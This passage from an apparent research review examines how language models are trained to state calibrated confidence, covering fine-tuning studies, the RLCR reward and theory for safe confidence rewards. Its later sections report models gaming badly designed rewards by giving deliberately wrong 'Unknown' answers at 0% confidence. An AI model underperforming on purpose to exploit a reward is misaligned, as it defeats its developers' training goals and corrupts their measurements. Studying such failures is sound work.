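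Steyvers and colleagues ran a stricter test by training GPT-4.1-mini on one of the three training sets and testing it on the other two, which differ in both content and format. Across the six pairings, AUROC rose by about 0.05 on average, compared with 0.16 when the training and test questions came from the same set. AUROC fell in one pairing, from 0.75 to 0.71 on TriviaQA after training on GSM8K.

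ECE fell in all six pairings, mainly because the model was so overconfident before training. The size of the drop depended partly on whether the training and test sets were similarly difficult. The model was right less than a third of the time on both GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, and after training on GSM8K, its ECE on MMLU-Pro was 0.08. It was right about half the time on TriviaQA, and after training on that set, its ECE on GSM8K was 0.38.

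That last model's accuracy on GSM8K math problems also dropped from 21% to 6%, although Steyvers and colleagues report that accuracy generally stayed about the same. The training text contains an answer as well as a confidence figure, so fine-tuning can change how a model answers. Training on all three sets avoided the drop.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that training on several domains transfers better than training on one, which fits the earlier finding that P(IK) carried over better after training on four tasks. But their evidence on stated confidence is inconclusive. The average AUROC gain on the three new sets was also about 0.05, and they report results for single-set training only on the other training sets, not on medicine, law or misconceptions. The combined training set was larger too.

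### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

If training improves a model's sense of its own uncertainty, the improvement should appear no matter how the model is asked about it. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by showing GPT-4.1-mini two questions and asking which one it was more likely to answer correctly. They trained one version only to rate single answers, another only to compare questions, and a third to do both. In the comparison training, the correct choice was the question on which the model's ten sampled answers had agreed more.

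The table gives results on the out-of-domain sets. The rating columns show AUROC. The comparing columns show how often the model picked the question with higher agreement, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Training | Rating: TruthfulQA | Rating: MetaMedQA | Rating: LegalBench | Comparing: TruthfulQA | Comparing: MetaMedQA | Comparing: LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
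| Rating only | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Comparing only | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Training on one task improved the model's performance on that task but left its performance on the other unchanged or slightly worse. Steyvers and colleagues infer that the model learned two separate routines instead of one sense of uncertainty that it could express in either form.

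The separation looks less complete when the comparisons are scored by which question the model answered correctly. In MetaMedQA pairs where the model got exactly one question right, the version trained only to rate answers picked that question 74% of the time, up from 66% before training. On TruthfulQA, it did slightly worse than before training.

The two tasks also differ in timing. In the comparison task, the model chooses between two questions before answering either, so its choice is a forecast, much like P(IK). In the rating task, it rates a finished answer. Some of the failure to transfer may come from this difference in timing rather than from the change between choosing a question and giving a number.

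Joint training gave GPT-4.1-mini its best scores on both tasks. It also lowered the ECE of the ratings to 0.13 on TruthfulQA and 0.15 on the other two sets, although the untrained model's ECE on TruthfulQA was lower still, at 0.10. The benefit may come partly from having more training examples, since the joint version could learn from the examples for both tasks.

Joint training raised the AUROC of Llama-3.1-70B's ratings across the three new sets to 0.74, from 0.70 with training on ratings alone. It lowered the model's comparison score to 0.66, from 0.69 with training on comparisons alone, but the model still compared questions better than the untrained version did. With only two models, we can't tell whether the difference between their results comes from their size, their earlier training or the fine-tuning settings, which also differed.

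### Gemma 3 4B and the missing examples of doubt

A similar method failed on a much smaller model when the training data had almost no examples of low confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, on trivia questions. He pre-registered the experiment, filing the method and success criteria before collecting results. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of answers and had an AUROC of 0.554.

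Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set the target according to how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He calls this self-consistency, but it counts correct answers instead of agreement, so the labels are closer to those for P(IK). He reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal and treats the trained model as a compressed version of it, but computing that signal for a new question requires already knowing the answer.

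The registered plan kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. This filter removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. Most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%, so the model could fit them by writing 95% every time. After training, AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. Under the registered rules, the decision was to stop.

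Cacioli then removed the filter and retrained the model in an unplanned experiment. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. When he assigned the same targets to questions at random, AUROC was 0.501, so learning to write confidence figures in the right format could not explain the gain.

The repaired model was still poorly calibrated. It gave 5% to about half its answers and 95% to nearly all the rest, but 22% of the first group and 77% of the second were right. These figures give an ECE of about 0.17. The model used almost only these two values because of its training labels, which came from questions it had mostly (85%) answered correctly either every time or never. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this by removing some of the questions on which all the answers agreed, but this made their training set much harder than the questions they later tested.

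On MMLU, which was not used in training, Gemma's AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Its accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, a gain that training on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to explain. The trained model wrote its answers in a different format, and Cacioli had to read them with a different program, so he treats the accuracy gain as unexplained. On trivia, the repaired model still lost about seven points of accuracy.

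The experiment used one small model and one training run, so it is weak evidence of how well larger models would do. However, it identified a cause of failure that could affect any model trained this way. The model learns to state low confidence from the questions it gets wrong, so deleting them removes the examples it needs, even though this may look like good data cleaning. Training also recovered only part of the available information. A linear probe on the middle layer of the untrained model predicted right answers with an AUROC of 0.837, better than the repaired model's stated confidence.

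### Learning from critiques

In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model learns more from an explanation of why its confidence was too high or too low than from a target number. They gave GPT-4o a question, a reference solution, and a smaller model's answer and stated confidence, and had it write a critique of that confidence. They then trained the smaller model to produce the critique. For comparison, they used plain supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with confidence targets of 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones, or a milder 80% and 20%.

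Plain SFT on such labels has a weakness that the averaged labels of Steyvers and colleagues avoid. If a model learns that a certain kind of answer is right 60% of the time, and then writes the more likely of the two labels, it will state 100% on every answer of that kind. Its stated confidence will then be poorly calibrated even if its internal probabilities are well calibrated.

For the out-of-domain test, Zong and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and tested them on MATH-Perturb, a set of altered competition math problems. The two models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering.

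| Training on StrategyQA | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: ECE | Qwen: AUROC | DeepSeek: accuracy | DeepSeek: ECE | DeepSeek: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.61 | 0.57 | 65% | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| SFT, 0% or 100% | 38% | 0.61 | 0.54 | 65% | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| SFT, 20% or 80% | 36% | 0.63 | 0.58 | 65% | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Critiques | 42% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 69% | 0.43 | 0.35 |

Zong and colleagues say that both kinds of plain SFT degraded out-of-domain and that critique training generalized robustly. The first claim is fair only in a weak sense, because most of the scores barely differ from those of the untrained models. Plain SFT did little even when they trained the models on math problems, so there was hardly any improvement to carry over to other domains. After that training, Qwen's ECE on MATH-Perturb was 0.62 with the extreme labels and 0.61 with the milder ones.

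Critique training did better on every measure in the table, but part of the gain in calibration comes from accuracy. Qwen's accuracy and ECE add up to about 0.99 before and after critique training, which suggests that the model kept stating nearly 100% confidence but got more answers right. The accuracy figures are consistent with a test set of about 230 problems, so the four-point gain in accuracy means roughly ten more correct answers.

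The DeepSeek model's AUROC was 0.27 before training, far below chance, and even after critique training, the answers it was less sure of were more likely to be correct. Its results were better when Zong and colleagues asked how uncertain it was about the question instead of how confident it was in its answer. With that prompt, critique training on StrategyQA lowered its ECE on the math problems from 0.47 to 0.38, a larger improvement than training on math produced. But its AUROC reached only 0.47, so it still did no better than guessing at identifying its mistakes.

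## Rewarding accuracy and calibration together: RLCR

Supervised fine-tuning needs a target confidence for every training answer, and poorly chosen targets can ruin the result. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these targets. The model writes an answer and a confidence figure, a program grades the answer, and the reward depends on both the grade and the confidence. Damani and colleagues at MIT call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

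### The reward and its guarantee

Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *q* be the confidence the model states. The reward is the ordinary RLVR reward minus the Brier penalty:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one −0.01. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

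$$p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

As with the Brier score alone, the best confidence is *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Suppose the model can choose between an answer with a 70% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance. With confidence set to *p*, the expected reward is 0.49 for the first and 0.09 for the second. The answer more likely to be right always has the higher expected reward, because *p*² increases with *p*.

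The 1 for a right answer is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer the model knows is wrong, given with 0% confidence, would score as well as one it knows is right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives an example of a 3-billion-parameter model gaming a confidence reward that lacks the accuracy guarantee. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule keeps the guarantee if the reward for a right answer is large enough. For the Brier score, the smallest reward that works is 1. With a smaller reward λ, a model that reports its confidence *p* honestly earns *p*² − (1 − λ)*p* on average. This is negative when *p* is low, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which scores 0.

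The proof describes the best possible behavior on the training questions. It doesn't guarantee that training will produce that behavior, or that the behavior will carry over to other questions. The expected reward also increases only slightly with improvement on hard problems. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, compared with 0.10 under RLVR.

### Questions with missing evidence

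Damani and colleagues started from the pre-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B and trained separate models on HotpotQA and on mathematics. A HotpotQA question normally comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. The researchers removed both of these from a third of the questions, one from another third, and neither from the rest, leaving eight paragraphs for every question. As a result, the model could answer many of the 20,000 training questions only from memory or by guessing. The math set had 15,000 problems with numerical answers and excluded those that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved more than 70% of the time.

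The model writes its reasoning, then an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and then a confidence between 0 and 1. One question in the modified HotpotQA set asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the remaining paragraphs only list his films. The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence, after noting that he had appeared in both French and Italian films. The RLVR model answered "American".

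The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", and HotpotQA training used exact matching, so "French" counts as wrong. The model therefore learns to predict both whether it has the fact right and whether its wording will match the reference. A language model judged answers more flexibly on most of the other datasets, so confidence learned on HotpotQA could be too low for them.

Damani and colleagues trained with GRPO, using 32 responses to each question. They left out the division by the standard deviation, a step that Bereket and Leskovec had found to cause overconfidence.

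### Results on HotpotQA and six other datasets

The main baseline is a model trained with RLVR and then prompted for a confidence figure. Damani and colleagues also trained two separate classifiers that take the question and the RLVR model's solution as input and predict whether the answer is right. One was trained with the logarithmic score and the other with the Brier score. The table gives results after training on HotpotQA. The out-of-domain figures are averages over SimpleQA (obscure facts), TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA, GPQA (expert-written science questions), MATH-500 and GSM8K.

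| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Out-of-domain: accuracy | Out-of-domain: ECE | Out-of-domain: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR and classifier (logarithmic) | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR and classifier (Brier) | 63% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 54% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
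| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLVR made out-of-domain calibration slightly worse than before training. The trained model's AUROC was 0.50 on all six datasets, and its average ECE equaled its error rate, so its stated confidence was close to 100% out of domain too.

RLCR reduced ECE to 0.03 in-domain but only to 0.21 out-of-domain, where the better of the two classifiers reached 0.24. Its out-of-domain advantage over the classifiers is clearer in AUROC, at 0.68 compared with 0.58 and 0.60. The methods are much closer on HotpotQA itself, where RLCR's AUROC was 0.80 and the Brier classifier's was 0.79 when some of the key paragraphs were missing, as in training.

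The classifiers' calibration also transferred unpredictably. They performed almost equally well on HotpotQA, so a developer who had only those results couldn't have known which one to choose. On SimpleQA, the logarithmic classifier had an ECE of 0.64 and the Brier classifier 0.06, but on GSM8K the logarithmic classifier had 0.07 and the Brier classifier 0.63. The Brier classifier seems to have given low confidence on most of the new datasets. This was appropriate for SimpleQA, where the RLVR model was right only 12% of the time, but not for GSM8K, where it was right 80% of the time.

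RLCR also reduced overconfidence in two other models trained on HotpotQA. OLMo-2-7B had an out-of-domain ECE of 0.20 after RLCR and 0.48 after RLVR, while Qwen3-8B had 0.17 and 0.29. But Qwen3-8B still had an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA after RLCR, so the reward doesn't ensure good calibration even in-domain.

### Comparison with a constant

The six datasets differ greatly in difficulty, so an average can hide large errors in both directions. The next table shows each dataset separately. Its last column gives the Brier score the RLCR model would get if its confidence on every question equaled its accuracy on that dataset.

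| Test set | RLCR accuracy | ECE, base model | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR | Brier, RLCR | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
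| GSM8K | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

RLCR clearly beats the constant only on TriviaQA and roughly ties with it on MATH-500. The comparison is demanding because setting the constant requires first grading answers from each new dataset. But it shows that RLCR's errors in the overall level of confidence usually hurt more than its ability to rank answers helped.

A fairer constant is 44%, the model's accuracy on new questions like those used in training. Stating 44% confidence on every question in all six datasets would give an average ECE of 0.24 and a Brier score of 0.26. RLCR scored 0.21 on both. So the better classifier's average ECE was no lower than the constant's, and RLCR's was only slightly lower. RLCR's AUROC of 0.68 is stronger evidence of transfer.

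The RLCR model adjusted its confidence to the difficulty of the dataset, but not enough. Its ECE implies that its average confidence was at most 46% on SimpleQA and at least 61% on CommonsenseQA. If the averages were close to those limits, confidence was about 15 points higher on CommonsenseQA, while accuracy was 79 points higher.

On CommonsenseQA, the untrained model's usual confidence happened to match its accuracy, as it did on TruthfulQA in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. RLCR raised ECE from near zero to 0.30 but improved AUROC from 0.62 to 0.73. Damani and colleagues note that RLVR's usual confidence also happened to match its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, where its ECE was 0.09.

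The researchers also tested calibration without using correct answers. They sampled several solutions to a question, averaged the model's confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 100%. RLCR's totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but were often higher on new datasets, so the model still gave too much confidence to contradictory answers. RLVR's totals were much higher than RLCR's.

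### The claim of 90 percent

MIT News reported in *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026) that RLCR reduced calibration error "by up to 90 percent", both on the tasks used in training and on entirely new ones. The researchers' project page makes the same claim under a heading that covers in-domain and out-of-domain results.

The "up to 90 percent" figure is accurate for familiar questions but overstates the improvement on new ones. On HotpotQA, the training dataset, ECE fell by 92% relative to RLVR. Across the six other datasets, average ECE fell by 55% relative to RLVR and 48% relative to the base model. The largest reduction among those six was 84%, on TriviaQA, while ECE on CommonsenseQA more than tripled. For the models trained on math, including one with an extra training stage, the largest out-of-domain reduction was about 86%.

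### Weaker transfer from mathematics

The model trained on math problems did less well on other subjects. In the table, the math figures are averages over three datasets (MATH-500, GSM8K and new problems from the training collection), and the out-of-domain figures are averages over HotpotQA and the four non-math datasets above.

| Method | Math: accuracy | Math: ECE | Math: AUROC | Out-of-domain: accuracy | Out-of-domain: ECE | Out-of-domain: AUROC |
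|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 48% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| RLVR | 73% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 53% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| RLVR and classifier (Brier) | 73% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 53% | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| RLCR | 73% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 51% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| SFT, then RLCR | 72% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 44% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

On math, the classifier was much better than RLCR at separating right answers from wrong ones. On other subjects, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.57 and RLCR's to 0.60, and their ECEs were 0.27 and 0.25, respectively.

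Neither out-of-domain ECE is good. The RLCR model solved 69% of new problems from its training collection. If it had stated 69% confidence on every out-of-domain question, its ECE would have been 0.26 and its Brier score 0.28, nearly the same as its actual scores of 0.25 and 0.28. Stating 50% every time would have done better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.25. The training did remove the extreme overconfidence of RLVR, but stating a fixed, moderate confidence would have done that too.

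The last row adds a short stage of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR. After math training, the model's written analyses had been generic and often didn't refer to particular steps in the solution. Damani and colleagues took the base model's solutions to 500 problems, had the larger model DeepSeek-R1 write a step-by-step check of each one, and trained the model on these checks, which included no confidence figures. Adding this stage gave the lowest out-of-domain ECE, 0.18, but accuracy fell to 44%.

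They read the model's responses and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a one-sentence warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 50%, but ECE rose to 0.21 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Some of the variant's apparent skill at judging answers may therefore have come from recognizing its own unrelated final answers, which are easier to spot than ordinary mistakes.

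### An independent test

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeats the math experiment with new training runs and a different selection of test sets. The paper proposes a rival method, which also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning, but the results it reports for the existing methods agree well with the original ones. The table shows averages over six datasets outside mathematics. The "separate estimator" is a second network trained to judge the RLVR model's answers.

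| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: ECE | Qwen2.5-7B: AUROC | Qwen3-8B: ECE | Qwen3-8B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| RLVR | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| RLVR and separate estimator | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| RLCR | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.66 |

RLCR again had a lower ECE than the estimator on new subjects, but the estimator was better at ranking answers to math problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, the estimator's AUROC on math was 0.72 and RLCR's was 0.58, but every method's ranking was close to chance on new subjects. Qwen3-8B could already rank its answers fairly well before training. RLVR removed most of that ability, while RLCR preserved it but added little.

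A control experiment by Lee and Lee helps explain how ECE can improve so much when AUROC barely does. They randomly shuffled their trained model's confidence figures among its answers, which keeps the overall spread of figures but breaks any link to a particular answer. Out-of-domain ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still far below RLVR's 0.50. Most of the improvement on new subjects therefore came from stating lower confidence in general. Their method adds two terms to RLCR's reward, and RLCR's own ECE of 0.20 was no better than the shuffled result.

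Other later experiments also found weaknesses in how RLCR's confidence ranks answers. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that RLCR's confidence on math problems clustered at high values and was almost never very low. RLCR had a lower ECE than that paper's new method on familiar questions, but not on unfamiliar ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tracked RLCR and two similar methods during training and found that the Brier score and ECE improved while AUROC got worse.

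According to the ICLR abstract, RLCR improves calibration with "no loss in accuracy". That holds for HotpotQA, where the one-point difference from RLVR is well within the margin of error. On the six other datasets, RLCR was about two points more accurate, almost entirely because of the math sets. RLVR training on HotpotQA had lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47% to 39%, and RLCR largely avoided this drop. After math training, however, RLCR was about two points less accurate than RLVR on new subjects. Lee and Lee found a larger gap when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its accuracy on math was 52% with RLCR and 59% with RLVR. RLCR is guaranteed to give a better answer a higher reward, but that doesn't ensure that a model will learn equally fast under both rewards.

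### Where the transfer comes from

RLCR uses a different reward from RLVR and also asks the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing. To separate the effects of these two differences, Damani and colleagues took RLVR and RLCR models trained on HotpotQA, added the request for an uncertainty analysis to the RLVR model's prompt, and removed it from the RLCR model's.

| Model | HotpotQA: ECE | Out-of-domain: ECE | Out-of-domain: Brier | Tokens per HotpotQA response |
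|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 92 |
| RLVR with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 224 |
| RLCR without analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 249 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. The analysis adds a smaller improvement and makes responses more than twice as long. But ECE understates how much the analysis matters on new datasets, where RLCR without it scored only about as well as the constant 44%. However, the researchers removed the analysis only at test time, and a model trained without it might have learned to estimate its confidence well without it.

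They also tested whether the analyses contain useful information by training classifiers on the RLCR model's responses, with the confidence figures removed, and on RLVR responses, which had no analysis. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with the analysis. A 7-billion-parameter classifier did about equally well with or without it, presumably because it could find the same warning signs in the solution. This test used only HotpotQA, so it doesn't show whether the analysis is what helps confidence carry over to new domains.

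Damani and colleagues also took the finished RLVR model and trained only its analysis and confidence with the Brier reward. Its out-of-domain ECE was 0.25 and its AUROC 0.57, compared with 0.21 and 0.68 for RLCR. From this comparison, they suggest two further explanations for RLCR's advantage. Learning to answer and learning to judge answers might reinforce each other when a model does both at once. Starting from the base model may also help, because RLVR can make a model's outputs less varied and so make it harder for the model to learn new confidence figures.

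That result fits either explanation, because the comparison model both started from RLVR and learned its confidence separately. Researchers could help distinguish the two explanations by alternating between training the base model's answers and its confidence, or by applying the full RLCR reward to the RLVR model. Damani and colleagues tested only one of the three explanations, the written analysis, on its own.

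## Confidence rewards that make wrong answers pay

RLCR's guarantee holds only if the reward for a right answer is large enough relative to the Brier penalty. If a developer doubled that penalty to put more weight on calibration, the model would earn more on hard questions by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

With *y* for the outcome and *q* for the stated confidence, as before, the new reward is

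$$R = y - 2(q-y)^2.$$

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q* = *p*, the expected reward is

$$p - 2p(1-p) = 2p^2 - p.$$

At *p* = 0.3, this is −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so giving up is better until *p* reaches 0.5. Under RLCR, honest confidence earns *p*² on average, which is never negative.

If a model occasionally writes "Unknown" with 0% confidence, and that response scores higher than its real attempts, reinforcement learning will make such responses more common, even if the model never reasons about the reward. The usual calibration measures won't reveal the problem, because a model that gets every question wrong and always states 0% confidence has an ECE and a Brier score of 0.

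### Three conditions for a safe reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid this problem in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). They let the reward depend on the stated confidence *c* in any smooth way, writing *f*(*c*) for the reward for a right answer and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one. A safe reward meets three conditions:

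- Higher confidence earns more on a right answer and less on a wrong one.
- The model earns the most on average by stating its true probability of being right.
- If the model states that probability, a better chance of being right earns more on average.

The doubled penalty meets the first two conditions but fails the third. The first condition is redundant, because Tan and colleagues prove that any reward meeting the second also meets the first.

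Their theorem turns the conditions into a test that a developer can apply to a formula. A reward is safe if and only if there is a function *h* with

$$h(c) = \frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad f(0) \ge g(0),$$

where *f*′ and *g*′ are the rates at which the two rewards change with confidence, and the values at 0 are limits as confidence approaches 0. The equation on the left balances the two rewards. Suppose a model is right with probability *c* and raises its stated confidence slightly above *c*. Its expected gain from right answers exactly cancels its expected loss from wrong ones, so it has no reason to move away from the truth.

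The inequality on the right rules out deliberate mistakes by requiring a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence. Checking that point is enough because *f* − *g* never shrinks as confidence rises, and *f* − *g* is also the rate at which the honest model's expected reward grows with *p*.

RLCR only just passes, because a right answer and a wrong answer both get a reward of 0 at 0% confidence. Doubling the penalty makes it fail, since the right answer then gets −1 and the wrong one still gets 0. Adding a logarithmic score to the correctness reward also fails, whatever the score's weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as its stated confidence approaches zero. A plain reward for correctness passes this version of the test, which allows ties, but it gives the model no reason to state any particular confidence. If *h* is below zero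 everywhere, honest confidence is the only best choice.

### Accuracy under safe and unsafe rewards

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward on four datasets: two math datasets, and an original and a modified version of HotpotQA. Questions in the modified version lack two source paragraphs, as in Damani and colleagues' version, but here the missing paragraphs were chosen at random. The table gives accuracy on new questions from Tan and colleagues' modified version.

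| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Correctness with doubled Brier penalty | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score at 19% weight | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Brier score only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Logarithmic score only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

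The doubled penalty cut accuracy by 16% on easy questions and by 54% on hard ones, which is consistent with the model giving up mainly on questions it is likely to get wrong. By the end of training, some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The full logarithmic score did more damage, as the theory predicts, because giving up earns a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%, compared with 50% for the doubled penalty.

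Rewarding only calibration drove accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets, because a wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets the maximum reward and is easy to produce.

At a lower weight, the logarithmic score did no harm. With a weight of 0.19, deliberate mistakes increase the reward only when confidence is below 1 in 203, which the model could not state because its lowest possible confidence counted as 1 in 202. A developer can therefore use a logarithmic score in a combined reward by giving it a small weight and limiting how extreme the confidence can be.

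The theory identifies when giving up would earn more reward, but it doesn't predict how often a model will learn to do it. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult math problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero even on easy problems, which the model solved 53% of the time under the correctness reward. On the hard problems in BigMath, another math collection, the same penalty lowered accuracy only from 32.3% to 31.9%. One possible reason is that a 32% average can include both problems the model nearly always solves and problems it never solves, and giving up on the ones it never solves doesn't lower accuracy. Tan and colleagues leave to future work when models learn to give up.

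In some settings, such as medical assistance, a model may do better to give up than to guess. Tan and colleagues describe how to build a reward with a chosen threshold *t* for giving up, by subtracting *f*(*t*) from *f* and *g*(*t*) from *g*. But this can make the model more cautious than intended. If we apply the method to RLCR, an honest attempt earns (*p* − *t*)² on average, while giving up with a wrong answer at 0% confidence earns *t*². Giving up then earns more until *p* reaches 2*t*, so a developer who chose a threshold of 25% would give the model a reason to give up even when *p* is 49%.

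### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

Safe rewards still differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. The penalty is the expected reward for honest confidence minus the expected reward for the confidence the model stated. For RLCR it is (*c* − *p*)², which is the same in both directions. Other rewards penalize one direction more. For example, the reward that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. The next table shows the penalty for a 20-point error when the true probability is 50%, for this reward and three others they tested.

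| Reward | Cost of stating 70% | Cost of stating 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 |

If a model's estimate of its chance of being right were exact, reporting it would earn the highest expected score under any of the last three rewards. The asymmetry matters when the estimate is uncertain, because the model then scores better on average by erring in the direction with the smaller penalty.

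The experiments mostly followed this order. After training on BigMath, the model was most overconfident with the correctness reward and slightly less so with an extreme version of the reward that favors overconfidence. It was well calibrated with RLCR and the hybrid. Similar trends appeared on the other datasets and in two more small models, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, where the model often failed to write its answers in the required format.

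A model can still learn poorly under a safe reward, meaning one that gives it no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. On the easy DeepMath problems, accuracy was 33% with the hybrid, 51% with RLCR and 53% with the correctness reward. Tan and colleagues describe the accuracies of the safe rewards as largely similar, which is true of the other three datasets but not of this one.

A reward that favours underconfidence may not protect users on unfamiliar questions. Kadavath and colleagues' model was sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident on new tasks, depending on its training data, and such a reward would reduce the first error but increase the second. Tan and colleagues' results don't show whether it would help on new tasks, because they come from the same datasets used for training.

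### Averaging over every user's threshold

Another route to a safe reward starts from a proposal by Kalai and colleagues, who argued that ordinary tests encourage guessing. They suggested announcing a threshold *t* with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.75, for example, a mistake costs 3 points. A model with probability *p* of being right expects

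$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a random threshold in the prompt for each question. In preliminary tests, the model declined to answer about as often whatever the threshold was. It declined even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, and its accuracy was often lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

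They then removed the threshold from the prompt and had the model state a confidence *q* instead. A simple rule could afterwards keep the answer if *q* was at least *t* and replace it with "I don't know" otherwise. This lets a single response serve users with any threshold, and its reward can be an average over all of them. If every threshold from 0 to 1 counts equally, the averages are

$$\text{right: } \int_0^q 1\,dt = q, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^q \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = q + \ln(1-q).$$

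These are the two halves of the Brier-log hybrid. Wu and colleagues arrived at a different reward because they rescaled the points before averaging. For each threshold, they multiplied all three scores by 2(1 − *t*) and added 2*t* − 1, so that a right answer earns 1, declining earns 2*t* − 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. The best choice at each threshold stays the same, but the stakes at high thresholds shrink. The averages become

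$$\text{right: } q + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2, \qquad \text{wrong: } -q + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = -q^2.$$

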